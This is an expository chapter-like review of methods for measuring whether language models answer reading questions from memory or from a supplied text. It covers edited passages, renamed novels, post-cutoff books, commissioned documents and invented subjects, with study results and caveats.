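A prompt can discourage a model from using what it remembers of *Pride and Prejudice*, but the remembered answers are still correct and still earn marks. Editing the novel can make them wrong, which turns agreement cases into conflict cases. If Charlotte Lucas marries an invented Mr Oakley in the edited copy, a model that answers "Mr Collins" from memory loses the mark.

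### Replacing the answer

The usual method is entity substitution, which means replacing the name, date or other answer in a text with a different one. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that does this for short passages:

1. The program takes a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer. It keeps the question only if the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
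2. It picks a replacement, usually an answer of the same type to another question in the collection.
3. It replaces every mention of the old answer in the passage with the new one.
4. The tester asks the same question again and marks the new answer as correct.

In one example, the passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and the program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan". When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, a model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan", and one that relies on memory will answer "Germany".

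The program can also choose replacements in other ways. In the table, the original passage describes Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven. The last column gives the share of passages in which the answer fitted grammatically. Longpre and colleagues judged this by hand on 80 to 100 examples of each kind.

| Replacement | Who guards the gates | Fits grammatically |
|---|---|---|
| None | Saint Peter | 98% |
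| Another name for the same person | Simon Peter | 86% |
| Same type, from another question | Mary Quant | 84% |
| Same type, chosen by popularity | John Wayne | 98% |
| Different type | The United Nations | 16% |

Human readers picked the intended answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of the passages where the answer had been replaced with one of the same type from another question. The altered passages themselves therefore cause some of a model's mistakes.

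### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues sorted the replies into original answers, substitute answers and everything else. They then calculated the memorisation ratio, which is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers. Zhou and colleagues later used this ratio to compare prompts.

Suppose a model answers 120 questions correctly with the original passages. The tester alters those passages and asks again. The model now gives the original answer 24 times, the substitute 72 times and something else 24 times. The ratio is 24 / (24 + 72), or 25%. The context-following rate is 72 out of 120, or 60%.

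Another model might give 5 original answers, 15 substitutes and 100 other replies. Its ratio is also 25%, but it follows the text in only 12.5% of its replies. A tester should therefore publish all three counts.

The ratio also depends on how the tester chose the questions. Longpre and colleagues kept those that a model answered correctly when given the original passage, but it may have answered some of these only by reading, not from memory. If the model in the example could answer just 60 of its 120 questions without a passage (closed-book), and all 24 original answers came from those 60, its ratio on the questions it had memorised would be at least 40%. Zhou and colleagues selected questions with a closed-book test, which gives a better measure of how often a model gives a memorised answer instead of the one in the text.

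Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the replies that exact-match marking had counted as neither the original answer nor the substitute. All 40 were for passages where the answer had been replaced with another of the same type. Of these replies, 47.5% appeared nowhere in the passage. A fifth were the original or substitute answer in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros".

Their results are now mainly of historical interest. They tested T5, a Google model that comes in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion weights. The version trained on Natural Questions, which contains questions people had typed into Google, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. The version trained on questions about news stories gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Larger models relied on memory more. For questions that were in the training set, or whose answers were,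 the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

A search program supplied the passages used to train these models. Many did not contain the answer, so the models did better in training by memorising answers and ignoring the passage. Adding altered passages to the training data cut one model's ratio on its training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Current models are trained very differently, so these rates are weak evidence of how they behave.

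### Why a model may reject an edited passage

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that entity substitution overstates how strongly models favour memory over the supplied text. In their example, a program changes "Washington D.C." to "London", so the sentence says that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", but the monument and the country both point to that answer, so the passage reads like a mistake.

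They therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first asked each model a question closed-book and had it write a passage supporting its answer. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A second program checked that each passage supported its answer. They dropped any question where the model changed its answer after reading its own passage, since its memory of the answer was evidently weak.

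All eight models followed the newly written passages far more readily than the patched ones. When two newly written passages were the only evidence, the memorisation ratio on questions about people, places and works ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%.

Coherence is probably part of the explanation, but the passages differed in other ways. One of the new passages names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, then adds that the government's website lists it as the capital and that the royal palace is there. Patched passages have no such invented support. Some of the new passages were also true, because when a model had remembered the wrong answer, the new passage gave the right one. Before any filtering, ChatGPT's closed-book answers were wrong about as often as they were right. A model may be more likely to follow a passage that corrects its answer than one that is false.

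Xie and colleagues' result for mixed evidence is more useful for a novel. GPT-4's ratio was 65.4% when one passage supported the remembered answer and one opposed it, compared with 8.9% when both opposed it. Passage length also mattered. ChatGPT gave the new answer 56.7% of the time with two full passages, but 18.8% of the time when the researchers cut the passage for the new answer to a bare statement of it.

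If a tester changes a fact in one scene of a novel but not in the others, the text contradicts itself. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Charlotte's marriage to Mr Collins comes up repeatedly, including when Elizabeth stays with the couple at Hunsford. If the tester changes only the proposal, one scene supports the new husband and many others still support Mr Collins. A model that answers "Mr Collins" may then be relying on the supplied text rather than on memory.

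Replacing every "Mr Collins" in the book with "Mr Oakley" removes the contradiction but leaves the plot unchanged. Mr Oakley is still a pompous clergyman who proposes to Elizabeth, marries Charlotte and will inherit Longbourn.

### Hiding a story's identity and changing its events

Changing the names in a story makes a model less likely to recognise and recall it, while changing the events makes the model's memory of the story wrong. Charles Perrault's *Cinderella* can illustrate both. In his version, the heroine drops a glass slipper as she runs from a ball at midnight, and the prince's messenger tries the slipper on every woman until he finds her.

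| Version of the tale | Who runs from the ball? | What does she drop? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cinderella (memory agrees) | A glass slipper (memory agrees) |
| Heroine renamed Marta | Marta (memory gives Cinderella) | A glass slipper (memory agrees) |
| Slipper changed to a silver glove | Cinderella (memory agrees) | A silver glove (memory gives a slipper) |
| Both changes | Marta (memory gives Cinderella) | A silver glove (memory gives a slipper) |

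If only the names are changed, the text and the model's memory still give the same answer to the question about the slipper. Renaming therefore works only if the model fails to recognise the tale, and a girl with two stepsisters, a pumpkin coach and a midnight deadline is easy to recognise under any name. Even the answer "Marta" is weak evidence that the model read the text closely, because a model that notices Marta has Cinderella's part needs only that one fact from the text and can remember the rest.

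The silver glove creates a real conflict whether or not the model recognises the tale, but it takes more work. The tester has to change Perrault's subtitle and the passages where the fairy godmother hands over the slippers, Cinderella loses one, her stepsisters try to force their feet into it, and Cinderella takes the other from her pocket. The stepsisters must now try to force their hands into the glove. The new object also has to suit the plot, which needs something that won't fit just anyone, so an umbrella would not work.

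Altering the text creates a conflict with memory only for the questions whose answers change. If the tester changes the slipper in Cinderella and nothing else, a question about the pumpkin can still be answered from memory. A test with 50 questions needs about 50 changes that are consistent with one another, so the tester ends up writing much of a new story.

Changing only some of the details in a text can itself lower a model's score. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced details in Wikipedia passages, models did worst with about half of the details replaced. A tester who makes both kinds of change should therefore also test each one separately to find out which lowered the score.

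### Renaming characters in television scenes

Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, measured what renaming does to scores on scenes from television, films and novels. They used three kinds of renaming:

- placeholders, so that Sheldon and Amy from *The Big Bang Theory* become P0 and P1
- names from the same culture, such as Andrew and Sally
- names from another culture, such as Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang

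They also compared three prompts for a task in which the model names the speakers in a scene. The first contained only the task. In the second, they told the model to recall the names from memory, without reasoning. In the third, they told it to identify the speakers from the characters' relationships, personalities and major events rather than from memory.

With the original names, the models scored about the same on the recall prompt as on the plain one, and seven or eight points lower on the reasoning prompt. Jiang and Ferraro infer that the models were already answering from memory. When asked which work a passage came from, the models did worst after the cross-cultural renaming, so it was the most effective of the three disguises.

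They then tested three models on six tasks before and after renaming the main characters. Each pair of figures gives the score with the original names, then the score with the new ones. The tasks use different scoring systems, so the drops are only roughly comparable between rows.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the speakers | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
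| Find mentions of the criminal in *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Link mentions of the same character | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Summarise an episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Choose a character's personality trait | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
| Answer questions about a *Friends* scene | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |

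GPT-4o's large drop of 46.2 points came on a task that is a poor stand-in for a reading test. The scene hides the speakers' names, and a reader who doesn't know the characters often can't tell who is talking from a few lines of dialogue. Renaming the characters stops the model from using what it knows about Sheldon, and adding short character descriptions written by GPT-4 made little difference. Even a perfect reader might therefore do badly on the renamed version.

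The questions about *Friends* are much closer to a reading test, because the answer is a phrase in the scene. Scores on them fell by only 2.8 to 5.7 points. Memory may still have mattered a lot, because changing the names left the events the same. A model that recognised the scene could still remember most of the answers.

Some of the losses may have nothing to do with memory. Jiang and Ferraro say their replacement names keep each character's gender, but the list they print for *Friends* is labelled as swapping genders. Monica becomes Bojing and Joey becomes Cuixia. GPT-4's description of the characters in a renamed scene used "he" for Bojing and "she" for Cuixia. Such a scene makes it harder to link pronouns to characters, even for a model with no memorised knowledge of *Friends*.

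Three people answered 100 multiple-choice questions, first with the original names and then with the new ones, to check that the new names did not make questions unanswerable. None marked a question as unsolvable. In the detailed results, the scores of the two who had never watched the series changed by +0.9 and −2.7 points, and the score of the one who knew it fell by 7.2 points. The main text, however, gives the largest change as 2.2 points. Because they answered the same questions both times, remembering their earlier answers may have hidden some of the added difficulty.

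### Altering whole novels

In *∞Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also known as InfiniteBench, annotators replaced prominent names in full-length novels, mainly those of the main characters, with unrelated ones. They made the same changes in the questions and answers. The novels came from SparkNotes and CliffsNotes, two publishers of study guides, so models are likely to know the plots well.

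The questions are often about small details, such as the colour of the dress one character wore when meeting another for the second time. Renaming both characters does not change the answer. For the summarising task, the researchers took reference summaries from the web and put in the new names. A model that recognised the book could likewise put the new names into a summary it remembered. Karpinska and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo could recognise well-known novels after this kind of renaming.

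Zhang and colleagues report scores only for the renamed novels, so readers cannot tell how much the renaming affected the scores. A closed-book run with the new names would have been a useful check on whether a model could identify the books from the questions alone.

Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *XL²Bench*, did compare altered novels with the originals. They made three altered versions of each one:

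- a translation, from Chinese to English or the reverse
- a version with new names, places and times, which a language model chose chapter by chapter
- a version with an unrelated short story inserted as an extra chapter

The table gives scores for InternLM2-Chat-20B, the only model in the comparison. The scores for answering questions, describing characters and role-play measure how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The chapter-counting score is the percentage of correct answers.

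| Task | Original | Translated | Details replaced | Story inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Describe a character | 22.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Count the chapters | 53.3 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Role-play a character | 11.7 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 13.8 |

Ni and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the alterations reduce the effect of contamination. The last column makes this doubtful. Inserting a story leaves every sentence of the novel in place, so anything the model memorised about the novel is still correct. Yet the score for describing characters fell almost as far as it did after translation. Some of the fall may be due to the test's added questions about the inserted story, but the model may also have performed worse because the story interrupts the novel.

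Translation has a similar weakness. It changes the wording but not the plot, and a model can remember a plot in any language. Translation also tests how well the model reads and writes the other language. In both cases, the tester needs to make the same alteration to a novel that the model doesn't know. If the score on that novel falls just as far, memory did not cause the drop.

### Finding the spells in Harry Potter

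An informal test from February 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a good result on an unaltered book. In the Hacker News thread *Claude Opus 4.6* (HellsMaddy, 2026), the user ck_one described giving Claude Opus 4.6 the first four Harry Potter novels, about 733,000 tokens, and asking it to find every spell. It found 49 of the 50 officially documented spells.

Fan websites list these spells, so the model could have produced most of the answer without using the supplied novels. Other users asked for the spells without supplying the novels and still got long lists, and one user counted 42 spells.

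The one spell the model missed, Slugulus Eructo, is weak evidence that it was reading the text. Ron casts this spell, which makes its victim vomit slugs, in the second book, but the novels never name it, so a model working only from the text would leave it out. A model reciting an official list would probably have included it.

Invented spells planted in the Harry Potter books would be a better test, since no website lists them. Their names should sound like the real ones and appear in ordinary sentences, because an odd word in a familiar text may be unusually easy to spot. The test also needs a control that plants the same spells in a fantasy novel the model doesn't know.

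Suppose a model finds all the real spells in Harry Potter but only 6 of 10 planted ones. It may have recited the real ones from memory, or it may have found them more easily because they occur dozens of times each and the planted ones only once. If the model also finds 6 of 10 planted spells in the unfamiliar novel, it probably has trouble finding anything that occurs once in a long text. If it finds 9 there, its knowledge of Harry Potter may have led it to overlook words that don't belong. For a fairer comparison with the real spells, the tester can plant some of the invented ones as often as the real ones occur.

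### Following a false text and understanding it

Even with a well-edited text, the test measures something narrower than comprehension. A model can answer "Mr Oakley" by finding a sentence that contains "Charlotte" and "married" and copying the other name. Longpre and colleagues tested a type of model that can only copy a phrase from the passage, so its memorisation ratio was necessarily close to zero. But after the edit, it copied the wrong phrase for at least 15% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and for 27% of those about news stories.

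Questions about the consequences of an edit are harder to answer by copying. In Austen's novel, Mr Collins will inherit Longbourn, so his wife, Charlotte, will one day be its mistress. Suppose the tester rewrites the plot so that Charlotte marries a naval officer and Mr Collins stays single, and removes Mrs Bennet's complaints about Charlotte one day running Longbourn. A model that accounts for the change should be able to infer that Charlotte has no prospect of becoming its mistress. No sentence in the edited text states this, and memory of the original gives the opposite answer.

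A remembered answer doesn't prove that the model failed to read the text. The model may have read the false statement, treated it as an error and corrected it. The instruction to answer only from the text is supposed to prevent this, but models don't always follow it. In that case the mistake is a failure to follow the instruction, and it would occur with a user's own documents only if the model favoured its memory over their contents.

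Edits can also change a model's answers without contradicting anything. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter, T5 gave neither name at least 15% of the time. In a sample of these replies, 40% were the original answer in another form, which the marking should have accepted. The rest suggest that part of the drop in accuracy after substituting a different answer comes from the edit itself. Replacing a name with an equivalent one is therefore an easy control to add. In a novel, for example, a tester can replace a character's name with a title or nickname.

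### When the model does not believe the text

If models make more mistakes with texts that contradict what they have memorised, altered texts would understate how well they use true ones. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues looked for this effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (September 2026). They gave nine models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to state the facts in a few sentences. Some lists were true, some had real names, places or dates swapped for others of the same type, and some used invented ones.

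Another model, Kimi K3, rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each output reported its list. On matched lists, the average was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for invented ones and 4.44 for swapped ones. Swapped facts scored 0.049 points lower than true ones, or about 1% of the scale. When DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same outputs, the difference was 0.177 points, about 3.6 times as large.

Kimi is the more believable judge. Kochelka and colleagues rated 540 outputs themselves while developing the judge's instructions and another 108 afterwards. They measured each judge's agreement with their ratings using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kimi scored 0.71 on both sets, while DeepSeek scored 0.56 on the first and 0.35 on the second.

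Kimi's ratings were also biased. They were higher than the human raters' by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were swapped. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty in Kimi's ratings. The annotated outputs were not a random sample, so the figures can't simply be subtracted, but Kimi's bias could easily explain the small penalty.

This reassuring result may not hold for famous novels, because the models often had no memory for the swapped facts to contradict. When asked to sort the lists into true, swapped and invented, the small models were right 33% to 36% of the time, about what guessing would give, and the two largest were right 52% and 54% of the time. However, the lists that the largest models classed as true and those they classed as swapped had almost identical ratings, at 4.94 and 4.92, so disbelieving the facts did the models little harm.

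The task was also easier than reading a novel. The model only had to restate a few facts directly in front of it. It didn't have to search for them, and no question prompted a remembered answer. Even so, memory occasionally overrode the text. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620. It had clearly read the supplied date in another case, because it rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl on the grounds that he had not yet been born.

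The disagreement between the judges matters for anyone who uses a model to mark answers about an altered story, because that model may have memorised the original too. It may mark "a silver glove" wrong because the original has a glass slipper. Telling the judge which facts were false did not solve the problem for Kochelka and colleagues. It made DeepSeek more lenient and lowered its agreement with the human ratings. A tester should give the judge the answer key for the edited text and check a sample from both versions by hand, because a judge that is reliable on the original may be harsher on the altered one.

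## Using texts the model cannot have seen

If a model has never seen a text, it has no remembered answers to questions about it, so a right answer must come from reading or guessing. Editing a known book such as *Pride and Prejudice*, however carefully, doesn't ensure this, because the model still remembers the original. Testers instead choose books published after the model's training cutoff, commission new documents, or write short passages about invented people and things.

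### Novels newer than the model

As early as 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by summarising short sections and then summarising the summaries (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils model that can summarize books of any length*, they tested it on the 40 most popular books of 2020, as listed by the readers' site Goodreads. The paper describing GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, so most of these books were probably too new to be in its training data.

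NoCha, the test of paired true and false claims, uses new novels so that memorised knowledge does not affect the scores. Karpinska and colleagues preferred this to a closed-book check because a model that fails without the text may still benefit from memory once it has the text. They recruited 23 people who had already read books published in 2023 or 2024, so the readers did not need to spend the eight to ten hours it takes to read an average book. For each pair, the reader usually wrote a true claim about the story, changed a detail to make it false, and explained what was wrong with the false version. NoCha has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, four of them classics. The books average 127,000 tokens.

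One pair of claims is about Robert Jackson Bennett's mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character called Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. The false claim is that she can. The object is actually a cure for poisoning, not a key. One model labelled the true claim false on the grounds that the key had not come from a particular wooden chest. It correctly labelled the false claim false, but its explanation included no objection to the chest, which that claim also mentioned. On a test of single claims, it would have got credit for that second answer.

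The table shows how often the six commercial models judged both claims in a pair correctly in 2024. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | All books | Classics | Published in 2023 | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 73.3% (11 of 15) | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 50.0% (24 of 48) | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 47.9% (23 of 48) | 45.7% | 51.2% |
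| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 31.2% (15 of 48) | 37.4% | 30.7% |

Five models with downloadable weights all scored below chance. Other people who had read six of the books checked a sample and agreed with the original labels on 72 of 76 pairs, or about 95%. All these models are more than two years old, so their scores don't show how well current models read novels.

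The models had almost certainly trained on the classics and may have trained on the 2023 books, but probably not on most of the 2024 ones. If memory had helped much, scores should have fallen from left to right across the last three columns. Only GPT-4o's scores did, and its high score on the classics comes from 15 pairs about *The Great Gatsby*, the only classic short enough for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on the classics than on the new books. Knowing a famous plot may not help much with claims as detailed as these, or the claims about the classics may have been harder for some models.

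Human readers can also confuse a book with other versions of it. One person who wrote claims about *The Great Gatsby* mixed up the novel with a film. None of the new books had a film version yet.

New novels are awkward to use because they are still in copyright. The Gemini models refused to process about 48% of the claims, probably for this reason, and only 354 pairs got an answer from all six commercial models. Testing is also expensive because the whole book must be sent again with each claim. Running Claude 3 Opus on the full set cost about $3,350.

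### Documents written for the test

Commissioning new documents avoids the copyright problem. For RepLiQA, Monteiro and colleagues hired a company whose writers produced 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each. The documents cover 17 topics, including local news, company policies and regional folklore, and the writers invented the people, places and organisations in them. Other workers wrote five questions about each document after seeing only an automatic summary. A separate group then answered the questions from the full document. About a fifth of the questions could not be answered from the document, so the test also covers how a model responds when the text lacks the answer.

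Monteiro and colleagues ran six models with and without the documents, on both RepLiQA and the older TriviaQA, to find out how much the documents mattered. The table shows recall, the percentage of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer.

| Model | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, without | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
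| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 80.9 | 64.4 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |

On TriviaQA, leaving out the document changed recall by about six points or less for every model except the smallest, so those models could get nearly their full score without it. On RepLiQA, the models did much worse without the document. The size of this drop is approximate, because only the scores with the document include the unanswerable questions.

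GPT-4o did better on TriviaQA without the document than with it. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that irrelevant details in the document distracted it. The instructions may also have lowered its score with the document, since they told models to decline when the document contained nothing useful. TriviaQA's makers collected the documents after the questions, so some may lack the answer, and GPT-4o may have declined questions it could have answered from memory.

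The RepLiQA scores for models given no document overstate what the models knew. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall was 34.7, but only 0.02% of its replies matched the correct answer exactly. It tended to write long replies, which are likely to contain some of the right words by chance.

Reply length also complicates the comparison between the two tests. Every model had higher recall on TriviaQA, but F1, which also penalises extra words, was sometimes higher on RepLiQA. Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 was 33.2 on TriviaQA and 55.4 on RepLiQA, probably because TriviaQA's answers are very short and Claude's replies were not. Monteiro and colleagues also used recall to suggest that GPT-3.5 reads private documents better than its larger successor, GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's F1 on RepLiQA was 61.9 and GPT-3.5's was 33.3. Comparing a model's scores on the same test with and without the document is more informative than comparing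 its scores on the two tests, though reply length can affect that comparison too.

A language model may have written some of the documents. The company said that its writers used no language model, but 25 documents end with a note that the conclusion is missing at the user's request, and 130 contain unfilled blanks such as "[Your Company]". Monteiro and colleagues ran a program that detects machine-written text, but the results were inconclusive. If a language model did write some of the documents, other models may predict their text unusually well, even without having seen it.

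### Passages about things that do not exist

Writing a sentence or two about something imaginary takes much less work. Basmov and colleagues took their 50 simple agreement cases, such as "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights", and replaced the subject in both the text and the question with an invented one, such as "the Zogloxians". A model has much less to recognise in a single sentence than in a famous novel with its characters renamed.

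They argue that texts contradicting what a model remembers give misleading results, just as texts agreeing with it do, because the model can understand the text and still be marked wrong for giving the remembered answer or for declining to answer over the contradiction.

To test this, they ran the three versions of the 50 sentences on two versions of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4, all from 2023, and on Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Every model was almost perfect on the imaginary sentences. On the conflicting ones, GPT-3.5 scored below 70, and so did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. GPT-4 with the other prompt, Llama 2 and Mixtral were almost unaffected by the conflict. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could plainly read such simple sentences, so the conflicting ones made them look worse at reading than they were. Of the mistakes on the conflicting sentences, 93% were refusals and 7% were remembered answers.

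Basmov and colleagues then changed the imaginary sentences so that they no longer answered the question "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" They instructed the models to reply "None" when the text gave no answer.

| Type of sentence | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights | Good for every model except Mixtral |
| Unlikely | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights | Much worse for most models |
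| Possible | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights | Very poor for all models |
| Conditional | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, ... | Very poor for all models |

In nearly 95% of its mistakes, GPT-3.5 treated the sentence as a plain statement and answered "women's rights" as if the "if" or "might" were not there. Memory of the Zogloxians could not have caused this, so it is a reading failure, and one that ordinary agreement cases would have been unlikely to reveal. Some of these questions are a little unfair, though. Asking what the Zogloxians fought for implies that they fought for something, and a person told that they might have fought for women's rights could reasonably give that answer.

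When Basmov and colleagues made the same changes to the sentences about real people and things, memory affected the scores again, but in the opposite direction.

| | Agrees with memory | Conflicts with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement, where the model should answer | Raises the score slightly | Lowers the score for some models |
| Possible or conditional statement, where it should decline | Lowers the score | Raises the score for most models |

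On the possible and conditional sentences, familiar facts made the models more likely to answer when they should have declined. Facts that conflicted with what they remembered made most models decline more often, so they were scored as correct for the wrong reason. Llama 2 often gave the remembered answer instead. For example, a model told only that the Deutsche Mark may be Germany's currency now might reply "Euro". Memory affected even the models that had seemed to ignore it on plain statements. Telling the models to ignore what they knew raised most scores but did not remove the differences.

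This strongly supports using imaginary subjects to test whether a model understands a particular kind of sentence. It is much weaker evidence about reading a novel, where the model must find the relevant sentence and combine it with others. An odd name such as "Zogloxians" also makes it obvious that the text is invented, so a model may treat it differently from a user's own documents.

### How long a text stays unseen

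Whether a text is unseen depends on the model being tested. The NoCha books from 2023 and 2024 were a reasonable choice for models released by mid-2024, but a model with a training cutoff in 2026 could have trained on all of them and on their reviews and plot summaries. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the claims private, which prevents developers from training on those claims but not on the novels, which anyone can buy. They planned to keep adding new books, and NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models* lists 164 more pairs of claims about 13 books, added in November 2024.

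The publication date is also an imperfect guide, because some of the NoCha readers received advance copies and reviewers often discuss a novel before it goes on sale. A tester should therefore choose books published some months after the training cutoff. If the model can search the web, the tester should also turn that off, because a search could return a summary of even a very recent book.

Monteiro and colleagues tried to make RepLiQA last longer by releasing it in five parts. The first came out in June 2024, the second in December 2024, and the others every two months until June 2025. They divided the documents at random within each topic, so all five parts should be equally hard for a model that has seen none of them. This gives a simple check for contamination:

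leakage gap = score on the first part − score on the latest part

If a model scores 75 on the first part and 62 on the latest, its leakage gap is 13 points, and it probably trained on the first part. The check works only while the latest part is newer than the model's training data. All five parts have been public since June 2025, so a newer model may have trained on all of them. Its leakage gap could then be close to zero even if all five scores are inflated.

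Testing can also expose a text. When a tester sends a document to a company's model, the company receives a copy and might train on it. Monteiro and colleagues therefore treat the first part of RepLiQA as exposed from May 2024, when they ran their own tests. Karpinska and colleagues also sent their novels and private claims to companies. A tester who wants to keep a text unseen for testing later models can run downloadable models on their own computers, or get the company to agree not to keep the text.

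### What a model can still guess

A model that has never seen a novel may know a lot about novels like it. Emily Henry's *Funny Story*, one of the NoCha books, is a romance, so a model can guess that the central couple will end up together. Scoring claims in pairs doesn't prevent this, because the model can judge both claims from the same guess, but a closed-book filter can remove such questions.

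Some new books also continue old stories. Colm Tóibín's *Long Island*, another NoCha book, is a sequel to *Brooklyn*, which came out in 2009 and became a film. A model may already have learned about the heroine and her marriage in training. Karpinska and colleagues told readers to write claims that depended on the book itself and not on the rest of its series. That stops a model from taking the answer directly from an earlier book, but what it learned about the characters could still help it follow the new one.

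General knowledge can help a model answer correctly even when every name in the text is invented. One RepLiQA question asks what the Banshee is an omen of in countryside folklore. Anyone who knows Irish folklore could answer "death" without reading the document. Another question asks what an invented Dr Moreno said about lack of sleep and mental health. Without the document, GPT-3.5 correctly replied that lack of sleep raises the risk of depression and anxiety.

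The NoCha results also suggest that general knowledge helps models with new fiction. The six commercial models got 56.4% of the pairs right for historical novels, 46.8% for contemporary ones and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy and science fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use what they know about the real world when a novel is set there. The historical score is hard to interpret because that group was small and, by the paper's definition, should include the classics. The comparison between contemporary and speculative fiction avoids this problem, but the speculative books were longer and their claims may have been harder.

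A correct judgement doesn't always mean that the model read the passage correctly. Three of the researchers checked models' explanations for correct judgements about seven books that the researchers had read. They found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

### Separating memory from difficulty

A low score on an unseen text may mean only that the test is hard. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% at finding the hidden sentence in a needle-in-a-haystack test of 128,000 tokens, while a slightly later version got only 40.2% of the NoCha pairs right. The models could not have memorised the hidden sentence and had probably memorised few of the NoCha answers, so the gap must come mostly from the difficulty of the task. Length is only part of that difficulty. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o just the story that a claim was about, usually less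 than a tenth of the length of the whole collection, it still got only 65.2% of the pairs right.

A model that scores well on RepLiQA may be good at finding facts in short reports but poor at following a novel. The answer to a RepLiQA question normally comes from one paragraph of a 1,000-word document, whereas 47.9% of 121 NoCha pairs that readers checked required evidence from across the whole book.

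A tester can't measure the effect of memory by subtracting a model's score on a new novel from its score on *Pride and Prejudice*, because the new novel may be longer or have a more complicated plot, and the questions may be harder. The altered Wikipedia passages that Tighidet and colleagues used avoid this problem, and planting invented facts in a famous book, as Ebrahimzadeh and Salili did with Balzac, at least keeps the surrounding text the same. A new novel has no familiar version to compare it with, so its score can show how well a model reads that book but not how much memory helps with a famous one.

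## Finding out which source an answer came from

Scores on altered and unseen texts describe how a model behaves over many questions, but they don't show where a particular answer came from. Suppose a model has *Pride and Prejudice* in its prompt and correctly answers that Charlotte marries Mr Collins. A tester who asks whether the answer came from the novel could mean any of three things.

| Claim | In the example | How to check it |
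|---|---|---|
| The text supports the answer | The novel contains a scene in which Charlotte accepts Mr Collins | Read the scene |
| The model used the text | The scene helped to produce the answer | Remove or change the scene and see what happens to the answer |
| The model reports using the text | Asked for its source, the model replies "the novel" | Ask it |

The novel supports the answer "Mr Collins" even if the model ignored the text, and a model's output can state that the model used the novel when it did not. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction between support and use for citations. In its terms, a citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

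### Quotations and citations

Testers often ask a model to quote the sentence that supports its answer. A model that has memorised the plot can produce "Mr Collins" from memory and then find a sentence in the prompt that fits. The quotation will be genuine and support the answer, but the answer did not come from it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Asking for the quotation before the answer doesn't prevent this, because the model can use the memorised answer to choose the quotation.

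If the book is very famous, the model may recite even the quotation from memory. A tester can check for this by changing a few unimportant words in the scene. If the quotation contains the new words, the model copied it from the prompt, though it may still have answered from memory.

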